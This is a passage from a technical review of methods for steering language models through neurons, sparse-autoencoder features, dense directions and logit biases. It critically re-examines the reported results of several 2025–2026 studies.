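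The verdict was correct for 11 of the 15 neurons. Answering "usable" every time would have been correct for 10, and one extra correct answer is no evidence of skill. The flip estimates were also crude, at 0.45 for almost every neuron, while the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70.

Guessing 0.82 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for the two Gemma neurons would have matched the average error of 0.14. The test therefore supports a rough limit for each family of models, but it does not show that one can predict which neurons within a model tolerate more.

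Two of the four wrong verdicts were about neurons 89% and 94% of the way through the model, where few layers remain and no dose changed the behaviour before the text collapsed. The third neuron had seemed destructive at a fixed dose but worked once Liu scaled the dose to the neuron's budget. The fourth had a weak effect, just short of the threshold.

The budget is still useful for planning a dose sweep. With B = 50, doses of about 10, 16, 22, 29, 37.5, 49 and 67 give alignments from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. This range covers most of the measured flips. Choosing doses by alignment also puts neurons with different budgets on the same scale.

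### Why gradient rankings missed these neurons

Ranking neurons by gradient put the language neuron in the bottom few per cent and the arithmetic neuron last in a pool of 61. The method's appeal is that a single backward pass scores every neuron in the model, for example by its estimated effect on the logit of the product minus the logit of the sum.

Liu explains this by expanding the output difference m as a function of the alignment x:

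m(x) = m₀ + αx + ½βx²

Here m₀ is the difference before any push, α is the gradient and β is the curvature. Suppose the model adds when m is negative and multiplies when m is positive, and that m₀ = −1. Neuron P has α = 1 and β = 0. At an alignment of 0.8, just before collapse, m is still −0.2, so pushing P never makes the model multiply. Neuron Q has α = 0 and β = 25. At an alignment of 0.3, m is −1 + 12.5 × 0.09 = 0.125, so the model multiplies. Ranking the two neurons by gradient puts P first and gives Q a score of zero.

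Useful neurons can resemble Q because they write in directions that barely affect the output until the change is large enough for later layers to amplify it. Ranking neurons by curvature does not solve this problem. In a scan of 200 neurons in each of two Qwen models, those with the highest curvature had no useful effect on arithmetic.

Liu also argues that gradients favour neurons with long write vectors, which use up their budget faster. This is a problem only if every neuron receives the same fixed dose, because the flip and the collapse both scale with the budget. Timing may matter more, since the gradients came from the next token, while the switch to multiplication took eight tokens to appear. The experiments did not test gradients taken over a longer answer or averaged over several doses, so they do not justify rejecting gradient methods in general.

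*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) independently reached a similar diagnosis for attribution patching, the gradient shortcut described earlier for ranking attention heads. The shortcut's main error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in a component's activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output. Nearly all of this error comes from how later layers respond. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

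The remedy is to divide the size of this error term by the size of the gradient estimate. A result near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate, so the component needs a closer look. Neuron Q has an estimate of zero and a large error term, so this check would flag it. Adding the error term to the estimate corrects most of the problem, but takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass for each flagged component. A version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. But patching only moves an activation to a value it takes on another real prompt. Steering doses can be much larger, and the approximation becomes less reliable as the change grows.

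### From candidates to a tested neuron

Liu instead finds candidates by activation contrast, which needs no gradients. The method runs the model on two matched sets of prompts, such as additions and multiplications, and ranks neurons by the difference in their average activation between the sets. It builds on Liu's earlier *Perturbation Probing* (2026), which used two forward passes per prompt to propose neurons and about 150 further passes to test them.

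A large difference makes a neuron worth testing, but it shows only what the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron may react to a multiplication sign after another part of the model has selected the operation. When Liu applied the contrast to refusal, the neuron with the largest difference had no usable dose, and 13 of 18 other highly ranked candidates also failed the dose test.

Showing that a neuron controls a behavior requires varying the strength of the push in both directions, with answers long enough for the flip to appear and random neurons of similar budget as a control. The prompts also need checking, as Liu's search for a neuron that would make a model sort numbers in descending order when asked for ascending order shows. The best neuron appeared to reverse the order for 17% of lists, but these were exactly the lists that began with their largest number, and many unrelated neurons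 had the same effect. The push had disrupted the sorting and left the first number in place, so the output looked like a reversal.

Some behaviours may have no single controlling neuron. Liu tried 1,200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found none that turned an ordinary answer into JSON, a structured data format. Liu then scored all 57,344 neurons in four layers by how much they promoted an opening brace, and tested the top 24 in each layer. Several made the model begin with a brace, but none produced valid JSON on most prompts. The model could write JSON when asked, so a lack of ability does not explain these results.

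How easily a behaviour can be switched also depends on the model. In *Perturbation Probing*, adding a residual direction changed English answers to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts, but only in 3 of the 19 models tested. Finding a good neuron in one model therefore gives little reason to expect one in another.

### Neurons and SAE features in circuits

If no single neuron is enough, a small group may be. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Because most neurons are polysemantic, researchers have often built circuits from SAE features. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that circuits built from neurons can work equally well.

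One study examined subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether the model follows "The parents" with "are" or "is". It kept the activations of the neurons with the highest attribution scores and replaced those of all the others with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and replacing the activations of just those 200 with their averages removed the preference almost completely. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, which are not neurons in the sense used here. Circuits built from neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from those coordinates.

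The rest of the improvement came from RelP, a modified gradient method. During the backward pass, it treats attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's activation function as constants. It usually found better circuits than the standard method, integrated gradients, and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the model names the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, they found 257 neurons and sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. A follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups and describes such neurons automatically.

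These results show that gradient methods can find neurons that control a model's output. They are consistent with the failures in the previous experiments because the tasks differ. The capital neurons were already helping to produce the answer, which is what attribution is designed to detect. The language neuron had to produce a behaviour that the prompt did not call for, using a much larger change. Attribution is a sensible first choice for weakening or redirecting something the model already does, while activation contrast is a better starting point for introducing a new behaviour.

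Neurons found on one prompt may not matter on another. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. They defined a task's circuit as the neurons selected for at least half of its prompts. This circuit typically covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a prompt. The figure may be low partly because the selected sets contained more than 20,000 neurons, many of them probably unimportant.

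The shared neurons were nevertheless specific to their task. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than zeroing another task's neurons did. For circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features offered no clear advantage over neurons. Their circuits were about as specific and only slightly more consistent. Two attribution methods, integrated gradients and RelP, shared only 16% of the neurons that either selected, so the best candidates to test first are those that recur across many prompts and appear with both methods.

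*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) also found that SAE features were no better than "neurons" for locating the variables a model uses in a task. But "neurons" in that paper means the coordinates of a hidden vector, so the result is not about feed-forward neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Many of the transcoders' features were nearly copies of individual neurons, with similar read and write vectors. In late layers of Gemma 3, these copies accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were also the features most likely to reappear when a transcoder was retrained. If a feature's decoder direction nearly matches a neuron's write vector, steering with the neuron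 should have much the same effect, and it doesn't depend on a particular training run of the transcoder.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in feed-forward layers, then applied a small trained correction. This changed the model's predictions less than using a transcoder did, although the transcoder reproduced the layer's output vector more accurately. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker activations mixed several meanings.

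Learned features did much better on narrow concepts. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B, which divides its feed-forward layers into many specialised parts, the figure for neurons was 20%. Copies of neurons were also much rarer in early layers. A learned feature is therefore the better candidate for a target as specific as one phrase, or for a concept that the model handles early.

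## Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature

Public SAE dictionaries often include a label for each feature, and choosing one for steering by its label alone is a common mistake. The labels usually come from a language model that has read the passages where the feature is most active, so they describe what the encoder detects. Steering adds the decoder direction instead, and amplifying a feature labelled "French text" may do little to make a model answer in French.

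### Input and output features

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, whose activity closely tracks particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens. They score every feature for each role, and both scores start from the top 20 logit lens tokens for the feature's decoder direction.

The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, note the token with the highest activation in each, and compute

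input score = share of these tokens that are on the feature's list

For example, 37 matches in 45 sentences give a score of 0.82.

The output score requires an intervention. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while amplifying the feature with a steering factor of 10. They then take the most probable token on the list and compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

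Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. On a neutral prompt, P is close to zero without steering, so one steered run is usually enough.

The rank term hardly affects the result. Gemma 2's vocabulary size, V, is about 256,000, so for a token ranked 1,000th, P is only 0.4% lower than the token's probability. A token ranked r can't have a probability above 1/r, so the rank term never lowers P by more than 1/V, or about 0.000004. The output score is therefore almost exactly the increase in the probability of the most likely token on the list.

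This makes it a good test for a feature that should produce a specific word, but it may undervalue a feature for a formal tone, which could make hundreds of tokens slightly more likely without making any of the 20 a probable next token.

Two features in Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. A layer-8 feature has spellings of "primary" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Arad and colleagues amplified it on the prompt "She saw a". Low amplification had no visible effect, medium amplification produced a sentence about a teacher, and high amplification made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The layer-22 "hair" feature mentioned earlier has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at high strength the model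 only repeated "hair". Even a feature with a high output score therefore needs to be tested at several strengths.

The two roles tend to appear at different depths. In a random sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the model typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in between usually scored low on both, but they may still be useful for steering. Both scores rely on the logit lens list, and a middle-layer feature may act through later layers in ways the list doesn't capture.

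A few features score high on both measures but can still mislead. One in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses". Another promotes "long" most strongly, but amplifying it produced "term". As with "primary", the model wrote the word that usually follows the top token. Both words were further down the features' lists, so the output scores were still high. Reading a few steered sentences would reveal the problem.

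Computing an output score takes about six seconds on one GPU, so scoring all 16,000 features in a layer would take about 27 hours. It is faster to search the logit lens lists for the target words first, which needs only the weights, and then score only the features that match.

### How much the output score improves steering

Arad and colleagues tested their filter on Gemma-2-9B with AxBench. They removed features with output scores below a threshold and averaged the AxBench score over the rest.

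| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in their own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to AxBench's published figures. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered runs, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21% at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). At layer 31, the unfiltered run already showed three quarters of the improvement over the published figure.

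Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they used different instructions or because the language model that rates the answers is inconsistent. The order of averaging probably matters too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five answers, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's method, both answers score zero, so the average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never lowers the score, so these results cannot safely be compared with the published scores of other methods, such as 0.630 for ReFT-r1 at layer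 20.

The filter also appears to drop concepts from the average, because each concept in this test has only one feature. The number of concepts left isn't stated, but no concept can score below zero. The averages before and after filtering at layer 20 therefore imply that at most 0.293/0.546, or 54%, of the concepts remained. At layer 31 the limit is 82%. The scores for prompting, fine-tuning and other methods cover all the concepts, so 0.546 is the expected score for a feature that has passed the filter, not for SAE steering on an arbitrary concept. If the only French feature has a low output score, that is a good reason to look for another feature or another way to control the model, but the filter doesn't help find one.

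A second experiment gives better evidence that the score itself is informative. Arad and colleagues steered with randomly sampled features on 50 neutral prompts and counted how often tokens from each feature's list appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Choosing only features from late layers raised the average to about 0.8, so layer depth does not fully explain the score's benefit. This test is less independent than AxBench because it uses the same token lists as the output score, but it shows that an effect on one token after one prompt extends to longer text and other prompts.

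### Interpretability and steering performance

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that are easy to describe also steer well. They trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

Wang and colleagues measured a feature's interpretability by having a language model read passages that activated the feature, write a description of it, and use the description to predict which of 14 other passages would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. They averaged this score over 100 features from each SAE and compared the result with the average AxBench score for steering with features from the same SAE.

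The rank correlation (Kendall's coefficient) between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was 0.298. This means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative at the two least sparse levels. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't test whether the most easily described features within one SAE steer better than the rest.

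Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to choose features, called change in token confidence. They amplify a feature by a factor of 10 after a neutral phrase and look at the probabilities of the *k* most likely next tokens:

C = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

change in token confidence = C with steering − C without steering

Despite the name, a higher C means the model is less confident. The paper uses *k* = 1, so C depends only on the top token's probability. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, C changes by log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and if it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, C changes by +1.39. A large change in either direction marks a feature as a candidate.

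This measure doesn't require a list of expected tokens, so it could find features that the output score misses. But it doesn't account for what the feature promotes, so a feature that makes the model write "the" could score as well as one that makes it write French.

For each SAE, they took sets of features from both ends of the ranking, varying in size from a single feature to the most extreme 20%. They tested the sets on AxBench and kept the best one.

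| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Change in token confidence reportedly improves on the output score by 52.52%, but the scores in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models, or 30% on average. The reported figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' improvements over no selection. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, those improvements were 146% for change in token confidence and 75% for the output score, a difference of 71 points.

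Even the 30% is probably too high, because keeping only the best set for each SAE inflates the score through luck. Suppose one feature in ten scores 1.3 and the rest score zero, so the average is 0.13. Picking two features at random and reporting only the better one would give about 0.25 on average, nearly twice as much. Wang and colleagues gave the output score sets of the same size, but this doesn't remove the advantage of trying both ends of the ranking and several sizes. A fairer test would choose the set on some instructions and report its score on others. As with the output score, selecting features also changes which concepts count towards the average.

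After selection, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, reports a correlation of 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22). The first version compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection and found a correlation of −0.07. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that interpretability may even harm steering among the best features, but values this close to zero don't support that. The lack of correlation may also be due to the measurements, since the selected sets can be very small, which makes their scores noisy, and the interpretability scores still describe the SAE as a whole.

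An interpretability score is therefore a poor basis for choosing between dictionaries. Both selection methods did better than no selection in all three models, but neither has been shown to find a good feature for a concept chosen in advance.

### When the label describes only part of the effect

Even a feature that steers strongly may not do what its label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that people usually check a label by amplifying the feature at one typical dose, which can miss its effects at other doses. They instead test a range of positive and negative doses, and compare single features with groups of features and with random directions.

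One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in answers where the model denied having thoughts or emotions. The feature was steered on questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 96 answers at each dose. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature reduced this to 34% at a dose of 500 and to zero at 1,000, though the figure should have stayed high if the label described the feature's effect. At 500, the model often wrote about being deep in contemplation, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal range of vocabulary, so most of the text was already deteriorating.

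Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example. Subtracting a feature with a similar label at a dose of 200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as one would expect. But the model also wrote as "we" in every answer, compared with 6% before, which nobody could have predicted from the label. The text was almost as varied as normal, and 89% of the answers passed the same check for repetition and vocabulary.

To look for a better label, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave language models sample texts without saying whether they came from steering. The models described the texts that most strongly activated the Qwen feature as introspection about personal thoughts and growth. They described the steered texts as philosophical contemplation applied to any topic, which is closer to the feature's effect. None of them suggested the original label, "AI self-disclaimer", so part of the mismatch may come from that label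 being inaccurate.

Two features are too few to tell how often labels fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 features that best distinguished Qwen's introspective answers and found no other convincing case. A feature for humans creating art steadily increased the philosophical vocabulary as the dose rose. Another seemed to reverse at a high dose, but only because the model had started to produce nonsense. The screen may have missed some cases because doses strong enough to change Qwen's style also tended to damage its text, so it is still unknown how common the problem is.

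Amplification also affected the three models very differently. The researchers amplified the feature most closely tied to each model's usual vocabulary on introspective questions while asking for a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine or instructions for changing a tyre. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of the answers, depending on the task, and the text was as varied as normal. In Qwen, it appeared in 53% to 73%, but variety fell to 39% of its normal level. Gemma's text broke down before the vocabulary appeared. Llama's SAE was the only one trained on the same chat model that it steered, which might explain its better result, though one example isn't enough to tell.

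Standard checks for broken text missed much of this damage. A detector that looks for the same word several times in a row flagged only 2% of the Qwen answers. Scoring text by how well the unsteered model predicts it can favor repetition over a real change of style, because repeated phrases are easier to predict. Comparing the share of distinct words in steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts is simple and more reliable.

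Comparing a group of features with a single feature is fair only if both distort the residual stream by about the same amount, because several vectors added together push the stream further than one at the same dose. Amplifying three Qwen features together at a dose of 500 put philosophical vocabulary into 89% of the answers about soup, engines and tyres, while one feature at that dose had no such effect. A single feature at a dose of 1,000, which distorted the stream about as much as the group did, put philosophical vocabulary into 56% of the answers. Using a group still helped, but much less than the comparison at equal dose suggests. None of the group's answers passed the check for repetition and vocabulary.

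### Feature splitting and groups of features

Producing a target behaviour may require several features because an SAE can divide one broad concept among them, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, an SAE may have separate features for anger, disbelief and swearing rather than a single feature for negative emotion. Amplifying just one of these would produce only part of the intended behaviour.

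The usual solution is to compare two sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and score each feature by how differently it behaves on them. One then takes the *k* highest-scoring features and adds up their decoder directions:

v = sum of āᵢdᵢ over the positive features − sum of āᵢdᵢ over the negative features

Here dᵢ is a feature's decoder direction and āᵢ is its average activation on the texts where it is more active. The result is an ordinary residual-stream direction built only from the chosen features.

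Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, show that the top *k* features aren't always the best choice. In Gemma-2-2B, performance usually improved at first as *k* increased from 100 to 1,500, but then levelled off or fell. They also combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th, and some of these combinations steered better than the top 100.

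They suggest that splitting explains this, because some parts of a concept may rank low even though they are useful for steering. As evidence, they point to low-ranked features with decoder directions close to that of a trained probe. This is only weak support, since probe directions are often poor for steering. Their method looks for the missing parts near the top-ranked features:

1. Rank the features with any existing score and keep a pool several times larger than *k*.
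2. Take the highest-ranked feature as a core feature, and add its *n* nearest neighbours from the pool. The nearest are those with the highest cosine similarity between decoder directions.
3. Continue down the ranking in the same way until the core features and neighbours together number *k*.
4. Multiply each neighbour's average activation by its highest cosine similarity with any core feature, so that distant neighbours count for less.

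For example, *k* = 100 and *n* = 3 give 25 core features and 75 neighbours if no feature appears twice. A neighbour with an average activation of 2 and a similarity of 0.25 enters the sum with a strength of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues added this procedure to four existing scores. These rank features by the difference in average activation, the difference in how often they are active, both together, or mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activity reveals about the behaviour. The three tasks were changing sentiment, reducing toxic language, and choosing between a supplied text and the model's memory when the two conflict. The table gives success rates in per cent. For SAE features, it gives the range over the four scores.

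| Model and task | No steering | Difference in means | Probe | SAE features, top *k* | SAE features with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 | 68.6–71.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 | 47.3–66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, less toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 | 74.5–85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 | 59.5–60.1 |
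| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 | 46.4–50.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, less toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 | 73.3–75.5 |

Adding neighbours raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, but the mean gain was only 1.4 percentage points. Nine gains were below 1 point, and the largest, for toxicity in Llama, was 4.5 points. On Gemma-3-12B, the success rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Fluency hardly changed. The choice of score made a much bigger difference. On Llama's sentiment task without neighbours, the success rate was 20 points higher with the best score than with the worst.

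The columns for difference in means and probes show dense directions, which come straight from the activations without an SAE. Groups of SAE features usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin. But on Gemma's knowledge conflicts, the plain difference in means beat all four SAE scores, even with neighbours. These results are much more favourable to SAEs than AxBench's, perhaps because the methods here combine many features and use labelled examples to choose them. Relying on labelled examples also removes one advantage of SAEs, which can supply directions without them.

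The neighbours varied in relevance. For a core feature for anger, the method found two sensible neighbours, one for swearing and one for strong negative reactions. For a core feature about differing values in relationships, it found one for programming errors. The reweighting gave this irrelevant neighbour more weight because its similarity to its core feature was 0.44, compared with about 0.2 for the two related to anger. It is therefore worth reading the neighbours' descriptions and logit lens lists before including them.

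Some selection is still better than just adding more features. In a separate test on toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, using ten times as many features lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 points, while adding neighbours raised it by 1.0 to 1.7. Because the gains from neighbours are small, it is probably better to start a new task by comparing two or three scores and several values of *k*, and to try neighbours only afterwards.

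### SAE features and dense directions in diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with fully masked or scrambled text and improves all positions together over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. A steering vector can therefore act on the whole text at every step. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared SAE features with dense directions in four such models: MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each), DREAM (7 billion) and LLaDA (8 billion).

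They steered towards positive sentiment, sport as a topic, and a more formal or informal style. For each target, they chose the 20 SAE features whose activations differed most between two sets of texts, relative to their spread. They then shifted these features towards their average activation on the target texts. The table shows a classifier's average confidence that the target is present, followed by a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5. All figures are averages over the three targets.

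| Model | No steering | SAE features, constant dose | SAE features, varying dose | Difference in means | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34%, 2.32 | 90%, 2.06 | 89%, 2.15 | 70%, 1.34 | – |
| SEDD | 33%, 2.23 | 98%, 2.00 | 89%, 2.17 | 97%, 2.12 | – |
| LLaDA | 35%, 3.56 | 95%, 2.56 | 85%, 2.97 | 53%, 3.41 | 64%, 3.15 |
| DREAM | 31%, 3.75 | 99%, 2.05 | 99%, 2.21 | 96%, 2.96 | 54%, 3.57 |

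The fairest comparison is between SAE features at a constant dose and the difference in means, because both act equally at every step. SAE features were clearly better in MDLM. In SEDD, the two methods were about equal, though the difference in means gave slightly better fluency. In DREAM, the difference in means had nearly the same effect as SAE features and did much less damage. In LLaDA, SAE features had a far stronger effect but reduced fluency by a full point.

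Zhou and colleagues conclude that SAE features are the more consistent choice, and this holds when the methods are judged only by their effect. However, the way they chose steering strengths makes the dense directions harder to judge. For each method, they tried strengths from 1 to 20 and kept the one with the highest confidence, subject to limits on damage. One limit was a perplexity below 100, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. They exempted dense directions from this limit in MDLM and SEDD, reasoning that these directions produced high perplexity at any strength. In MDLM, the difference in means had an average perplexity of 309, compared with 86 for SAE features, so the two methods were compared at different levels of damage.

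The range of strengths may not have suited both methods either. In LLaDA, the difference in means had little effect and left fluency almost unchanged, so the strength may have been too low. In MDLM, even the lowest strength may have been too high. Comparing the methods at equal fluency, with a separate range of strengths for each, would settle this.

The varying dose in the table follows when each attribute appears. In MDLM, half of the change in the topic features happened within the first 2% of the steps, but the sentiment features took 23%. Zhou and colleagues therefore steered each attribute most strongly when its features were growing fastest. When they compared settings with equal confidence, the varying dose gave better text than the constant one in 82% of cases. They didn't try this schedule with dense directions, so its benefit can't count as an advantage of SAE features. It might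 work just as well with a difference in means.

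## Acting on the logits

Changing a logit has an exact, predictable effect on the next token and, unlike changing the other handles, doesn't require access to the model's activations. As Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) note in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, major hosted services and software packages let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens.

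### How a bias changes a probability

Because adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by eᵇ, a token with probability p ends up with

p′ = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

A token with probability 0.2 has odds of 0.25. Adding b = −2 to its logit multiplies those odds by e^−2 ≈ 0.135, which lowers them to 0.034 and the probability to about 0.033. The other tokens gain the freed probability in proportion to what they already had, so their order stays the same.

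The same bias does little when the model is nearly certain, since b = −2 only lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.93. But the software applies the bias at every step, so small effects add up over a long text. A word with a 1% chance at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and b = −2 cuts this to 13%. With b = 2, the word would appear about seven times on average, whether or not it fitted the context.

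Setting a token's logit to minus infinity makes its probability zero, so the token never appears. But a word can have several tokens, for example with and without a capital letter, and most ideas can be worded in several ways. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lowered the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which reasoning models often use when they recheck their work or try another approach. Other passages in which the model rechecked its work or changed approach became more common. The penalty had removed some of the usual wording without changing the computation that led the model to recheck.

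### Ways to choose the biases

The simplest method is a fixed token bias, which adds the same numbers to the same tokens at every step. For a few tokens, people can choose the numbers by hand. Cohen and colleagues learn a bias for the whole vocabulary:

1. The model answers many training questions, and a program checks each answer.
2. The method samples positions from these answers. Whenever a token appears at a sampled position in a correct answer, it earns a credit of 1 divided by the probability that the model had given it. This keeps common tokens from scoring highly just because they are common.
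3. Each token's total credit, divided by the number of sampled positions, estimates how often answers are correct when the token is inserted at a random position. The bias is the logarithm of this estimate plus a small constant, shifted so that the average bias is zero.

If inserting one token leads to a correct answer 40% of the time and inserting another does so 30% of the time, the first token's bias is higher by about ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, ignoring the small constant.

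Adding a fixed bias to the logits of Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark from 30.3% to 33.1%. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, a gain of only three correct answers out of 45. The bias mainly promoted mathematical formatting, phrases that open a solution and a marker for stopping, and it discouraged restating the question. It probably helped the model more with presenting its answers than with the mathematics. A fixed bias is ideal only if the same tokens should get the same relative boost in every context, which is more plausible for a stopping marker than for the digit 7.

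*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the bias depend partly on context. The method first scores every token by how much more common it is in texts with the desired style than in other texts, allowing for the uncertainty of small counts. At each step, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, so unlikely tokens get no boost. If those 50 tokens held 30% of the probability among the 100 candidates, the boost raises their share to 66%.

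Guidance by a second model makes fuller use of the context. GeDi (Krause et al., 2021) uses a small language model trained to write in either of two styles, such as polite and rude. For each possible next token, it compares how likely the text so far plus that token would be in each style. If the text is three times as likely in the polite style, the estimated probability that it is polite is 3/4, assuming both styles were equally likely at the start. GeDi raises this estimate to a power that sets the strength of the guidance, then multiplies the main model's probability for the token by the result. This is equivalent to adding a multiple of the estimate's logarithm to the token's logit.

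DExperts, also from 2021, uses two extra models, an expert trained on text with the desired quality and an anti-expert trained on text without it:

z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the main model's logit for a token, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the expert and the anti-expert. If the expert gives "please" a logit of 3 and the anti-expert gives it 1, then α = 1 adds 2 to the main model's logit for "please". If the expert and anti-expert score a token equally, its logit doesn't change. Both GeDi and DExperts need extra training, and both add computation for every token.

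Contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced, scores each token by its log probability under a stronger model minus its log probability under a weaker one, to avoid the weaker model's typical mistakes. Suppose that for "The capital of Australia is", the strong model gives "Sydney" 0.4 and "Canberra" 0.3, while the weak one gives them 0.5 and 0.05. The scores are −0.22 for "Sydney" and 1.79 for "Canberra", so the method picks "Canberra". It considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the strong model, such as those with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. Otherwise, it would pick a nonsense token with a probability of 0.0001 under the strong model and 0.000001 under the weak one, which scores 4.6. Zhang and colleagues' method for setting levels of formality is similar, but it compares one model's predictions with and without a style instruction.

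An and colleagues compared their method with GeDi, DExperts and prompting on Llama 3.1 8B. Each method rewrote text for one of three reading levels, and a language model judged 84.5% of their method's outputs to be at the right level, compared with 35% to 39% for the other three. For politeness, their method scored 77.2%, DExperts 68.8%, prompting 56.7% and GeDi 22.1%. Three human readers identified the intended reading level in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the level, while random guessing would get 33%.

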